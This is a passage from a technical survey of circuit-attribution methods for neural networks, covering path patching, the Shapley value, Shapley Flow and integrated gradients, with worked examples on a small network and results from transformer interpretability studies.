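G_T(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀.

Here x₀ feeds the path that skips both blocks, x₁ the path through f₀ alone, x₂ the path through f₁ alone, and x₃ the path through both. When all four equal x, the result is the original output. To find out whether f₁ uses what f₀ wrote, we give x₃ the reference input x* and leave the others alone:

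f₁(f₀(x*) + x) + f₀(x) + x.

This is the same tree of separate branches as in the algebraic expansion, which gave no way to add them up. Patching doesn't need to add them, since f₁ still receives one combined input and processes it as usual. The small network becomes a₁ + b₁ − a₂b₂, where a₁ and b₁ feed the direct paths and a₂ and b₂ feed the paths through c.

The software never has to build the whole tree, because all the patched paths receive the same reference input x* and can share computations. If only the path that goes through f₁ but skips f₀ keeps the actual input x, the output is f₁(f₀(x*) + x) + f₀(x*) + x*, and the software needs to compute f₀(x*) only once.

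Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give another reason for sharing one reference input. If three identical components feed an average, a shared reference input gives a value that the network could produce by itself, while three different reference inputs give a mixture that later components may never have encountered.

Sharing also affects which paths count as important. If f₀(x) is roughly −x, the skip connection and the path through f₀ cancel. Patching either one alone changes the output a lot, while patching both with the same x* changes almost nothing. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues consider such a pair unimportant on the inputs they tested, even though each path is important by itself.

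Pearl had already defined the effect that a treatment transmits through a chosen set of paths. The chosen paths receive the treatment's value and all the others receive the reference value, which doesn't require holding a mediator fixed. Path patching with copied inputs computes this path-specific effect for a deterministic network, but in the opposite direction. Pearl starts from the reference and sends the actual value through the paths of interest, while Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues start from the actual input and send the reference value through the paths they believe to be irrelevant.

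### Scoring an explanation

In this framework, a hypothesis is a claim that only the paths in some set P matter for a behaviour. To test it, we keep the actual input on those paths, put the reference input on all the others, and call the resulting output G_P(x, x*). If the hypothesis is right, the output should hardly change. The average unexplained effect is

AUE(P) = average of δ( G(x), G_P(x, x*) ),

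where δ measures how far apart two outputs are and the average runs over pairs of actual and reference inputs. Dividing by the average total effect, which is what results from patching every path, puts the error on a common scale:

proportion explained = 1 − AUE(P) / average of δ( G(x), G(x*) ).

A hypothesis that includes all paths scores 100 percent, and one that includes none scores 0 percent. The score can be negative if patching only some of the paths distorts the output more than patching all of them.

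This measure takes the distance on each input before averaging, so errors on different inputs cannot cancel. Wang and colleagues had instead compared averages, finding that their circuit reached 87 percent of the model's mean logit difference. Sentences where the circuit's logit difference exceeded the model's could have offset others where it fell short. The proportion explained can also mislead. If δ is a difference in loss and the model is normally right and confident, patching every path raises the loss greatly, so even a poor hypothesis scores near 100 percent.

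In the small network with a = b = 1 and a reference of zero, the total effect is 1. Taking δ as the absolute difference gives these scores:

| Paths that keep the actual input | Output | Proportion explained |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0% |
| a → d | 1 | 100% |
| a → d, b → d | 2 | 0% |
| a → d, b → d, a → c → d | 2 | 0% |
| all four | 1 | 100% |

The path a → d scores perfectly by itself, but adding a second genuine contributor reduces the score to zero. Testing more inputs would show that the first hypothesis fails. When a = 0 and b = 1, for example, the network outputs 1 even though a → d carries nothing. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore treat the choice of inputs as part of the claim.

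### Testing the induction-head story

The main experiment tested Elhage and colleagues' 2021 account of induction heads. It used a two-layer transformer with eight heads per layer and no MLP blocks, trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The test data were the first 300 tokens of each of 100,000 texts held out from training. Head 0.0 attended to the previous token, and heads 1.5 and 1.6 looked like induction heads. Replacing everything that passed through those two induction heads changed the loss by an average of 0.702 per token, which counted as 0 percent explained.

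In the simplest version of the account, an induction head's query depends only on the current token, its value only on the token it copies, and its key only on what the previous-token head wrote. This version explained 28.2 percent. The researchers then added paths in three stages:

| Paths added | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| Simplest account | 28.2% |
| First-layer heads reading the current token, or for keys also the one before | 48.6% |
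| Queries and keys that use several recent tokens | 55.2% |
| Keys of head 1.5 that use the copied token itself | 73.5% |

The first addition helped because several first-layer heads attend partly to their own position, so they pass on a transformed copy of the current token. The second allowed for longer matches, in which the model looks for two or more tokens in the same order as before. Three tokens was the shortest window that performed well.

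The third came from checking how the loss changed on individual tokens. The patched model did badly on names that had already appeared, such as "Bat" in "Batiste". Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues proposed that head 1.5 also "parrots", copying tokens that tend to recur whether or not the context matches. This fits the average error before they added these paths, which was 0.777 on uncommon repeated tokens and 0.219 on tokens where induction helps.

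Patching therefore showed that a plausible explanation of a tiny model left out most of what its induction heads did, and it helped locate the missing part. The final score of 73.5 percent is harder to judge, because including more paths usually raises the score and including all of them guarantees 100 percent. That score is impressive only if the set of included paths is still small. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe the additions as modest.

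The errors are also not additive. When tested separately, the simplest claims about values, queries and keys left 36, 51 and 47 percent unexplained, respectively. These sum to 134 percent, but the three claims tested together left only 72 percent unexplained.

### Following a change along one path

"Path patching" now often means patching an edge, which is a single connection between two components. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines it as replacing what component i sends to component j and measuring the change in the output. An edge usually belongs to many paths, and patching it changes all of them together. In a residual network with 12 blocks, for example, the edge from block 4 directly to block 6 lies on 2³ × 2⁶ = 512 paths, because a path can use or skip each of the three blocks before block 4 and each of the six after block 6.

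Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE* (short for Isolating Path Effects), confine the change to one path. Take a path that runs through components a, b and c to the output. Write x_a, x_b and x_c for the inputs these components receive in the actual run, and x_a* for the reference input to a. The method computes

- Δ_a = f_a(x_a*) − f_a(x_a)
- Δ_b = f_b(x_b + Δ_a) − f_b(x_b)
- Δ_c = f_c(x_c + Δ_b) − f_c(x_c)

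and adds Δ_c to the final residual stream before computing the logits. Component b receives its normal input plus the change from a, and passes only the resulting difference to c. Other components that read from a or b see no change. To delete the path instead of substituting a reference value, the method sets Δ_a to −f_a(x_a).

In the small network, changing a from 1 to 0 along the path a → c → d changes the product at c from 1 to 0. Since d subtracts c, the output rises from 1 to 2, so this path contributed −1. Copying the inputs and patching a₂ gives the same answer, and the two methods agree in general when only one path changes. The step-by-step method takes less compute because it runs only the components on the path.

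There are still far too many paths to test each one, so Brunello and colleagues search backward from the logits. They score each component that could come last on a path by changing its output and passing the change to the logits. If the score reaches a threshold, they extend the path backward to every component that could come before it, and repeat until they reach the embeddings. Searching forward would be harder because the effect of a partial path depends on everything downstream. They tried estimating that effect from gradients, but the estimates were poor in the lower layers, where the early choices matter most.

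The pruning assumes that a complete path contributes no more than its final stretch does, but cancellation can make this false. Suppose a late block's input is x + f₀(x), and f₀(x) is roughly −x. The input is then near zero for every x, so substituting the block's reference output changes almost nothing and the search drops the block. Yet patching either the skip path into the block or the path through f₀ alone could have a large effect.

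Lowering the threshold reduces this risk but makes the number of paths to evaluate grow exponentially. Brunello and colleagues consider the current version unsuitable for much larger models. On a public benchmark, it did well with GPT-2 small but poorly with Qwen-2.5, which has more layers.

### Why the effects need not sum to the output

Even an exact measurement of one path's effect depends on its context, which is the set of other paths patched at the same time. Liu and colleagues distinguish two extremes. The remove-one effect is the change from giving one path the reference input while all the others carry the actual input. The keep-one effect is the change from giving one path the actual input while all the others carry the reference. This is Pearl's path-specific effect for a single path. Putting reference values into an actual run is called noising, and putting actual values into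 a reference run is called denoising.

In the small network, removing a → c → d raises the output from 1 to 2, so the path's effect is −1. Keeping only that path leaves the output at 0 + 0 − 1 × 0 = 0, so its effect measured this way is 0.

| Path | Remove one | Keep one |
|---|---|---|
| a → d | 1 | 1 |
| a → c → d | −1 | 0 |
| b → c → d | −1 | 0 |
| b → d | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 0 | 2 |

The output is 1, so neither column satisfies completeness. Removing one path at a time counts the product twice, because removing either path also removes the product. Keeping one path at a time omits the product, which is zero unless both paths are present. For arbitrary a and b, the sums are a + b − 2ab and a + b, respectively, while the output is a + b − ab. In a linear network, the two columns would be identical and would sum to the output.

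Both columns are correct, but they measure different things. The −1 is the effect of a → c → d failing in the working network, and the 0 is the effect that path can have alone.

The same problem seems to occur in large models. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) examines how Gemma-3-27B passes information about a rhyme from the last word of a line to the line break. Patching the route through five heads had 90 percent of the effect of replacing the whole residual stream, but patching ten or fifteen had less effect than patching five. The extra heads may work against the rhyme, or the heads may interact, and we can't tell which from the totals alone.

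Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do ResNets Route?*, report a more severe failure in image classifiers. They ran ResNet-18, which has eight residual blocks, with each of the 256 possible combinations of blocks switched on. The sum of the 256 outputs was about 79 times as large as the intact network's output, and its top-ranked class matched the intact network's for only 0.6 percent of images. They conclude that switching blocks off is a meaningful intervention but that the outputs are not separate contributions of paths. The conclusion is right, but this sum would fail even in a linear network, because the path that skips all eight blocks is present in all 256 outputs, while the path through all eight is present in only one.

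### What a sufficient set leaves out

A low average unexplained effect shows that a set of paths is sufficient to reproduce a behaviour, but the set may omit other paths that contribute to that behaviour. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of identical voters who decide by majority. With five voters, any three who keep the actual input determine the result, whatever the other two do. A hypothesis that names only those three has no unexplained effect, but it gives no credit to the other two, who contribute equally. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues would still prefer it to the full list because it is shorter.

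Removing one voter at a time works no better. If the vote is five to none, removing any one voter doesn't change the result, so all five voters score zero.

Real networks rarely contain identical voters, but several correlated signals can feed a function such as the sigmoid, which flattens out for large inputs. Once a few strong signals push the input into the flat range, the rest hardly change the output, so a small set scores almost as well as the full one. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-", which the model tends to complete with a larger number. Paths that avoided attention heads or ran through a chosen 8 of the 144 heads accounted for 98.0 percent of the behaviour. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) finds that 38 of a model's 672 heads reach an accuracy of 0.89, compared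 with 1.00 for the full model and 0.34 for random heads. Neither result implies that the remaining heads do nothing.

Wang and colleagues proposed a stricter test to catch such omissions. If a circuit contains everything relevant, then removing any group of heads from both the circuit and the full model should affect the two equally. Their IOI circuit passed for random groups, but a search for the worst groups found one that opened a gap of 3.09 in the logit difference, or 87 percent of the model's original score. Checking every group is infeasible because the number of groups grows exponentially with the size of the circuit.

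### Patching as a test of hypotheses

Defenders of path patching can reply that it was meant for stating and testing claims about which paths matter on a given set of inputs, not for dividing a total. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues present it this way, and they say explicitly that the average unexplained effect measures sufficiency, not completeness. They also say that patching can refute a hypothesis but cannot prove one, since proof would require trying every possible input.

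For that purpose, sums of 0 and 2 are not a problem. If a → c → d were irrelevant, patching it would leave the output at 1. Patching it changes the output to 2, so the path is relevant however we divide the −1.

The reply is weaker when researchers use the size of an effect to measure importance, as they do when ranking heads or discarding edges. ACDC, an algorithm that Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, works backward through a model, patches each edge in turn, and permanently removes the edge if the output changes by less than a threshold. Applied to the five voters, it would remove the first two it tested and keep the other three, because patching any of those would then reverse the result. Testing the voters in another order could leave a different three, although all five are identical.

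## Averaging over every combination with the Shapley value

Patching gives a → c → d an effect of −1 or 0, depending on the context. We have no reason to prefer either number as the path's share, so we could measure the effect in every context and take an average. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's joint earnings among its members, is one such average.

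### The formula and its axioms

A cooperative game has n players and a payoff v(S), which is what the group S earns without the other players. Suppose the players join one at a time in a random order. A player's marginal contribution is the change in payoff when they join, and their Shapley value is the average of this change over all n! orders:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

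The sum is over every group S that does not include player i. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i.

In a network, the players are the paths, and v(S) is the output when the paths in S carry the actual input and all the others carry the reference input. Each marginal contribution is then the effect of patching one path while the other paths stay fixed.

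The argument for this average rests on four axioms, which Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, state for machine-learning models:

- **Efficiency:** the shares sum to the payoff of the whole group minus the payoff of nobody. This is completeness.
- **Symmetry:** two players who would add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
- **Null player:** a player who never changes the payoff gets nothing.
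- **Additivity:** if a payoff is the sum of two others, each player's share is the sum of their shares in those two.

Only one division satisfies all four. We can write any payoff as a sum of simple games, each of which pays a fixed amount when every member of some group is present and nothing otherwise. In each simple game, outsiders get nothing because they are null players. Members get equal shares by symmetry, and efficiency sets each share at the amount divided by the size of the group. By additivity, a player's share in the original game is the sum of its shares in the simple games.

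If we accept the axioms and the payoff, they determine how to divide interactions. Most of the rules in the earlier sections break an axiom. Freezing one factor of a product violates symmetry, the floor in UNPACK violates efficiency, and the softmax in DePass violates the null player axiom by giving credit to parts that add nothing. Additivity is the least intuitive axiom, but it suits logit differences well, because a head's share of logit(Alice) − logit(Bob) is then its share of the first logit minus its share of the second. It is also needed to make the division unique. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, point out that if we drop any one of symmetry, null player and additivity, other divisions satisfy the remaining axioms.

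### The four paths

With a = b = 1 and a reference of zero, the payoff in the small network has three simple parts. It pays 1 if a → d is present, 1 if b → d is present, and −1 if both paths through c are present. Dividing each part equally among the paths it needs gives the shares directly. Averaging over the 24 possible orders gives the same result, since each path through c comes after the other in half of them:

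| Path | Effect in half of the orders | Effect in the other half | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a → d | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a → c → d | 0 | −1 | −1/2 |
| b → c → d | 0 | −1 | −1/2 |
| b → d | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | | | 1 |

For arbitrary inputs, Liu and colleagues give the shares as a, −ab/2, −ab/2 and b. Accumulated gradients give the same shares here. The −1/2 is the average of the answers we got by freezing a and by freezing b, but it isn't the effect of any single intervention.

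The rule also gives each of the five identical voters 1/5 of the credit, because the third voter to join decides the result and each voter is equally likely to be third. Patching credited either none of them or only three.

### Filters, heads and their inputs

In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) extended the method to components inside large networks. They measured how much each of the 17,216 filters in Inception-v3, an image classifier, contributes to its accuracy. A filter is a small pattern detector that the network applies across the whole image. To remove a filter, they fixed its output at its average over a set of images. Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values reduced accuracy from 74 to 38 percent, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 8 percent. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. These results are evidence that the top-ranked filters matter most,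 but they don't test whether the method gives each filter the right amount of credit.

*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) approximates the Shapley value with less computation for attention heads in GPT-2, BERT and TinyLlama. It adds a head's own payoff to half of its interaction with every other head, and ignores interactions among three or more. This would be exact for the small network, where only two paths interact. But the payoff in this study is based on entropy and measures how varied the heads' most-attended positions are, so a large share doesn't imply that a head helped to produce a particular output.

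With only three players, exact values are cheap. Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, use the Shapley value to divide a head's credit among its query, key and value, which UNPACK simply gives a third each. Each of the three comes either from the actual prompt or from a reference prompt. The payoff is how strongly the head's output points in the direction that separates the right answer from the wrong one. There are eight combinations, and the query's share is

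φ_Q = ⅓ [v(Q) − v(∅)] + ⅙ [v(QK) − v(K)] + ⅙ [v(QV) − v(V)] + ⅓ [v(QKV) − v(KV)],

where v(QK), for example, is the payoff when the query and key come from the actual prompt and the value comes from the reference prompt.

If the head contributes only when the query, key and value all come from the actual prompt, each gets a third of the credit, as in UNPACK. If the head attends equally to every position whatever its query and key are, all four brackets are zero and the value gets all the credit.

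On the IOI task, Saurez and colleagues found that queries account for most of the credit of the heads that copy the right name. This fits the earlier finding that the steering heads act on the copying heads through the copying heads' queries. For the steering heads, keys account for the largest share of the credit.

The three shares sum to the change in the head's score between the two prompts. A second procedure then passes credit back to earlier components. As printed, the algorithm multiplies by the later head's importance twice, so the credit it passes back need not add up to that head's total. It also covers only the last token position.

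### Crediting the edges of a graph

In a network, one player often acts through another. Suppose an early head copies a signal of 1 from the input and writes it both to the output and to a later head, which copies what it receives to the output. The players are the two heads, and an absent head writes its reference value of zero. The early head alone produces 1, the later head alone produces 0, and both together produce 2. Averaging each head's added contribution over the two orders gives the early head (1 + 2)/2 = 3/2 and the later head (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2.

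The Shapley value splits the unit that passes through both heads equally between them. If we added another copying head to this route, each of the three would get a third of it, although the output would be the same.

Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2021), in *Shapley Flow*, avoid this by giving credit to edges. They designed the method for causal graphs of a model's inputs, in which the season might affect the rain and the rain might make the pavement wet, but they note that one can expand the model into a graph as well. An edge works like a channel for messages. Until a message passes, the node at the far end goes on using the reference value of the node at the near end. The procedure is as follows:

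1. Start with every node at its reference value and set the source to its actual value.
2. Choose a random order for the edges that leave the source. Follow the first edge, update the node it leads to, choose a random order for that node's outgoing edges, and continue in this way until the output changes or stays the same.
3. Add the change in output to every edge on the route just followed.
4. Go back to the last node with an unused outgoing edge and continue from there, until no edges are left.
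5. Average the results over all possible choices of order.

In the example with two heads, the route straight from the early head to the output adds 1, and so does the route through the later head:

| | Shapley value with heads as players | Shapley Flow (sum of outgoing edges) |
|---|---|---|
| Early head | 3/2 | 2 |
| Later head | 1/2 | 1 |
| Sum | 2 | 3 |

The credits in the last column sum to 3 because the unit that passes through both heads counts once for each. Efficiency holds in a different form, because the credits on the edges crossing any cut between input and output sum to 2. The credit entering a node also equals the credit leaving it. Adding more copying heads to the route wouldn't reduce any component's credit.

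Wang, Wiens and Lundberg prove that their method is the only one that satisfies efficiency on every cut, versions of the null-player and additivity axioms, and a new axiom called boundary consistency. Boundary consistency requires an edge to get the same credit however much detail the graph shows elsewhere. The method guarantees this by following each change through to the output before making another. The proof needs no explicit symmetry axiom because averaging equally over the orders already builds symmetry in.

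For the small network, the rule leaves the 8 of the 24 orders in which both paths from one input come before both paths from the other. The average over these 8 is still 1, −1/2, −1/2 and 1.

Singal, Michailidis and Ng (2021), in *Flow-based Attribution in Graphical Models*, also follow how a change at the source nodes spreads through a graph. Their recursive Shapley value divides the credit among the sources and then passes it down the graph. It too is the unique solution to a set of axioms about flows, so we can't choose between sets of axioms based on uniqueness alone.

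Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, object that in both methods, only the source nodes can introduce credit. If a variable depends partly on its parents and partly on something else, it gets no credit for the independent part. Wang, Wiens and Lundberg deal with this by attaching a separate noise source to each variable. Sun and colleagues instead propose DAG-SHAP, which fixes what individual edges transmit, always setting the edges into a node before the edges out of it. It then credits each variable with the sum of the credit on its outgoing edges.

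Their example has x₁ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, x₂ = x₁ + u with u drawn the same way, and y = max(x₁, x₂). For x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, they report shares of 3/4 and 5/4 when the variables are the players, but 3/2 and 1/2 with DAG-SHAP. They conclude that only DAG-SHAP correctly ranks x₁ first. However, they calculate these shares as if y averaged 0 before anything is set, whereas under the paper's own definition it averages 1. Correcting this gives shares of 1/4 and 3/4 for the variables and 1/2 each for DAG-SHAP. Edge intervention still moves credit from x₂ to its cause, x₁, but no longer ranks x₁ first.

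The objection is weak inside a neural network, because every component after the input is a fixed function of earlier ones. DAG-SHAP would also be less informative there. In the small network, c already has its actual value once a → c and b → c are set, so the edge from c to d would get zero credit.

### The cost of averaging

Computing a path's exact Shapley value requires its effect in all 2^(k−1) contexts, where k is the number of paths. With four paths, each has eight contexts, and 16 runs cover them all. If the players are instead the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, each head has about 10⁴³ contexts. If they are the model's 9.5 × 10¹⁶ paths, the number of contexts for each path has nearly 29 million billion digits.

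Sampling makes this manageable when there are not too many players. We draw a random order and add the players one at a time, recording the change in payoff at each step. One order takes n + 1 runs and gives one measurement per player. The average of a player's measurements over many orders is an unbiased estimate of its Shapley value, and halving the typical error takes four times as many orders.

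Wang, Wiens and Lundberg used 10,000 orders for each explanation. Sun and colleagues used only 128 for a graph with 100 variables and 200 edges. They report that two independent estimates differed by about 5 percent and that tripling the number of orders reduced the difference to 3.7 percent.

Ghorbani and Zou needed larger savings, since a single order of the filters in Inception-v3 takes more than 17,000 evaluations. They used two shortcuts:

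- When so few filters are present that the network no longer works, they assume that adding another one changes nothing.
- They keep sampling only those filters that could still fall on either side of the cutoff for the top 100. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit method, after gamblers choosing among slot machines.

On a smaller network with 2,976 filters, the second shortcut reduced the number of samples needed per filter from about 100,000 to fewer than 10,000 for most filters. The estimates stayed close to those from ordinary sampling (a rank correlation of 0.988). The first shortcut saved nearly another factor of ten.

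It is still impossible to treat every path in a language model as a player, because testing even one ordering of GPT-2 small's paths would take about 10¹⁷ runs. Researchers have to use heads, filters or groups of paths as players instead, although the shares can depend on the grouping.

### Symmetry between early and late components

Symmetry is easy to accept for the two paths through c because their roles are interchangeable. Frye and colleagues argue that it is less reasonable when one player causes another. If one input variable determines a second and can be recovered from it, both carry the same information. When the payoff is calculated by inferring missing variables from known ones, symmetry requires the two to share credit equally, but we might prefer to give all the credit to the cause.

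Asymmetric Shapley values therefore keep the other three axioms but give some orders more weight. For example, causes might always join before their effects. Frye and colleagues found that sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value in a model that predicts income from census data. When sex joined before variables it influences, such as marital status and occupation, it had the largest value of any variable.

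Their argument is about causes in the data, but it is tempting to apply it to components, especially since we know a network's causal order exactly. Consider the two heads again:

| Order | Early head | Later head |
|---|---|---|
| Early head always joins first | 1 | 1 |
| Later head always joins first | 2 | 0 |
| Both orders equally | 3/2 | 1/2 |

When we patch heads, putting the cause first gives the disputed unit to the effect, because an absent later head stays at its reference value and the early head can't yet act through it. In the census model, the cause gets the unit instead, because setting the cause also changes what we infer about its effects.

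We know from the causal order which head acts first, but not which head should get the credit for a unit that needs both. If we dropped symmetry, we would therefore replace an equal split with a choice of order that needs its own justification. In the small network, adding both of a's paths first assigns the whole −1 to b → c → d, as freezing a did.

The dispute over input variables continues. *Beyond Shapley* (2026) repeats the case for relaxing symmetry when features are heavily correlated. *cc-Shapley* (2026) finds that a modified form of the asymmetric values treats an intermediate variable differently depending on whether the features cause the target or result from it. This inconsistency shouldn't arise inside a network, because the computation runs in only one direction.

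Shapley Flow avoids the problem by giving both heads full credit for what passes through them, but this means we can no longer add up credits from different depths.

### Contexts that no input produces

Only four of the small network's 16 contexts correspond to an input it could receive. In the other 12, the two copies of a or the two copies of b differ. Some of these contexts produce outputs of −1 or 2, although the original network's output always stays between 0 and 1 when its inputs do. One can reasonably question whether such outputs should influence an explanation of normal behaviour.

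The same question arises for input features. Frye and colleagues mention a spliced census record in which someone has never married but is a husband. Kumar and colleagues consider a model trained with a third feature that always equals the product of the first two. Replacing that feature independently of the other two produces inputs unlike any in the training data, for which the model's outputs may be arbitrary. Kumar and colleagues also describe work by Slack and colleagues, who built discriminatory models that behaved fairly on the artificial inputs used by a popular Shapley method, so the discrimination did not show in the explanations. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) concludes that some groups of features should not count at all, whereas in game theory every group is acceptable.

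A defender can reply that we find out what a component computes by putting it in unusual contexts. Patching a single path already creates such a context, because a₂ is then 0 while a₁ is 1. Anyone who trusts that experiment can't reject the Shapley value just because it uses mixed inputs.

This reply works better for small departures than for the whole average. The formula gives each group size the same total weight, so with 144 heads, half of the weight falls on contexts in which at least 72 other heads are patched. When researchers replace activations with averages, as Ghorbani and Zou did, the network no longer works in many of these contexts, which is why their first shortcut saves so much computation. Reference activations from another prompt disrupt the network less, since patching everything gives the normal run on that prompt, but partial mixtures can still be strange.

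The choice of contexts to average over matters more when a path's effect varies more between them. Liu and colleagues measured the effects of 100 paths through one neuron in a small digit-recognition network, testing each path in 3,001 contexts. Many of the effects varied considerably, so averaging over different contexts could give noticeably different shares.

### One rule, many payoffs

The uniqueness proof applies only once we have chosen a payoff. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, list several ways to define a model's output when some features are absent. We can replace the missing features with values from one reference input, average over many reference inputs, or average over the data that match the features we know. They argue that these choices give such different results that the uniqueness proof loses its meaning.

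One of their examples is a model that computes y² and ignores a second feature, x. The input to be explained has x = 5 and y = 5, values that are rare in the data and occur only together. Knowing x therefore reveals y, so the version that averages over matching data credits each feature with 11.25. The axioms still hold for the payoff, in which x is informative, but not for the model, which never uses x.

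Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22 because averaging over matching data can credit unused features and requires a separate model of how the features are related, while replacing features independently creates unrealistic inputs. *shapr* (2025), a software package, favours matching data because a model's output on implausible combinations has little practical relevance. Real features are seldom independent, but when they are, the two versions give the same values, as *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) notes.

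Sundararajan and Najmi recommend using a single reference input, a version they call Baseline Shapley. They prove that it is the only method satisfying a set of axioms that apply to the model itself instead of the payoff. Path patching with one reference input fits the description of Baseline Shapley, so the dispute over matching data is less of a problem for paths than for features.

Other choices remain. Ghorbani and Zou measured accuracy and replaced activations with averages, while Saurez and colleagues measured alignment with an answer and used a second prompt. The same head could have very different Shapley values under these two payoffs, even if both calculations are correct.

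A score described as a Shapley value may not be one, as a dispute about attention flow shows. Attention flow treats attention weights as pipe capacities and calculates how much can flow from each token to the output. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, argued that these flows are Shapley values if all the players are in the same layer, because blocking one token would not affect the flow through the others. Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, replied that flows from tokens in one layer can share a pipe further on. If two tokens could each send 0.5 through a node that can pass on only 0.5, each token's contribution depends on whether the other is present. The calculation might also divide the 0.5 unequally between them, which would violate symmetry. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks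 for language and vision transformers* (2025) still cites the original claim as established.

Metzger and colleagues calculate each token's flow separately and define a group's payoff as the sum of its members' flows. They acknowledge that this makes the flows Shapley values only trivially. Any list of numbers is the Shapley value of a game in which each group's payoff is the sum of its members' numbers, so the Shapley axioms support an attribution only if we have an independent reason to care about the payoff.

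## Accumulating gradients between a baseline and the input

Computing exact Shapley shares requires testing more contexts than is feasible. It takes less computation to move the input gradually from its reference value to its actual value and record how much of each small change in the output comes through each path. Over a small enough step, a smooth network is approximately linear, so the effects of the paths add. Summing each path's effects over all the steps gives shares that satisfy completeness.

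### Integrated gradients

The method was first used to give credit to inputs. An input's gradient is the rate at which the output changes as that input changes. Multiplying the gradient by the size of the input gives a quick estimate of its importance, but the estimate fails where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(1 − x, 0), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x would get no credit even though the output depends only on x.

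Their solution, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the reference input x* to the actual input x. Input i gets the share

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ*) · ∫₀¹ (∂y/∂xᵢ) dt,

where y is the output and we take the gradient at the point x* + t(x − x*). In the example, with a reference of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The average is 1/2, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives x a share of 1.

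In practice, a sum over a limited number of points approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues report that this takes 20 to 300 gradient evaluations.

### Splitting the gradient among paths

The chain rule says that the derivative of the output with respect to an input is a sum over all the paths between them, where each path contributes the product of the derivatives along its edges. If we put this sum inside the integral, every path p gets its own term:

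C_p = ∫₀¹ (product of the derivatives along p) · (dxᵢ/dt) dt,

where xᵢ is the input at which the path starts. This term is the path contribution.

Two residual blocks show why this works when the algebraic expansion did not. The output x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x)) does not split into four terms, but for a single number x its derivative does:

(1 + f₂′)(1 + f₁′) = 1 + f₁′ + f₂′ + f₂′f₁′.

Each term belongs to one of the four paths. The paths still affect one another, because f₂′ depends on the combined input x + f₁(x). If f₁'s output changes, the path through f₂ alone can therefore receive a different share of the credit.

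In the small network d = a + b − ab with a reference of zero, the inputs at time t are ta and tb. The direct path a → d has a derivative of 1 throughout, so its share is a. On a → c → d, the derivative of c with respect to a is tb, and the derivative of d with respect to c is −1. The share is

∫₀¹ (−tb) · a dt = −ab/2.

By the same reasoning, b → c → d also gets −ab/2. At a = b = 1, the four shares are 1, −1/2, −1/2 and 1, which sum to the output.

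The chain rule also gives credit to whatever determines an attention pattern, without needing a convention like the equal thirds in UNPACK. A component that raises all of a head's attention scores equally gets no credit through those scores, because the derivative of the softmax in that direction is zero.

### Conductance and influence paths

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, took the first step from inputs to the inside of a network. They defined a neuron's conductance as the part of the integrated gradients that flows through it. Their formula sums over all the inputs, and computing it was slow enough that they limited one of their tests to 100 images. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that the sum collapses into

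∫₀¹ (∂y/∂h) · (dh/dt) dt,

where h is the neuron's activation. This costs about as much as ordinary integrated gradients. It also shows that conductance is the same method applied to a hidden layer, except that the layer's activations usually follow a curve while the input moves in a straight line.

Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020) extended the chain rule to whole paths in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*. They studied how an LSTM matches a verb to its subject, as in "boys … run". An LSTM is an older kind of language model that reads one word at a time and carries information forward in memory cells. For the reference input, they replaced the subject's embedding with the midpoint between the embeddings of its singular and plural forms. The output was the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the incorrect one.

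One path had the largest average share of the total positive credit in every type of sentence tested. It passes through the first layer to a memory cell in the second, and stays there until the verb. Its share ranged from 47 percent in the simplest sentences, which had 16 paths, to 3 percent in sentences with more than 40,000 paths. When another noun came between the subject and the verb, that noun's influence followed a similar path, and pushed the model toward the wrong verb form if the two nouns differed in number.

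To test this, the researchers fixed parts of the network at their average values. On sentences with one intervening noun, the full model was right 87 percent of the time. Fixing the subject's main path reduced this to 51 percent, about chance, while fixing everything else instead gave 70 percent. The path is necessary for this task, but the rest of the network contributes too.

### Why the shares always add up

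Path contribution is mathematically the same quantity as an influence path, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They extend it to any part of a network by defining the credit of a group of paths H as the sum of its members' shares:

C(H) = Σ_{p in H} C_p.

Suppose the groups H₁, …, H_K together contain every path exactly once. Then

C(H₁) + … + C(H_K) = Σ_p C_p = ∫₀¹ (dy/dt) dt = y(x) − y(x*).

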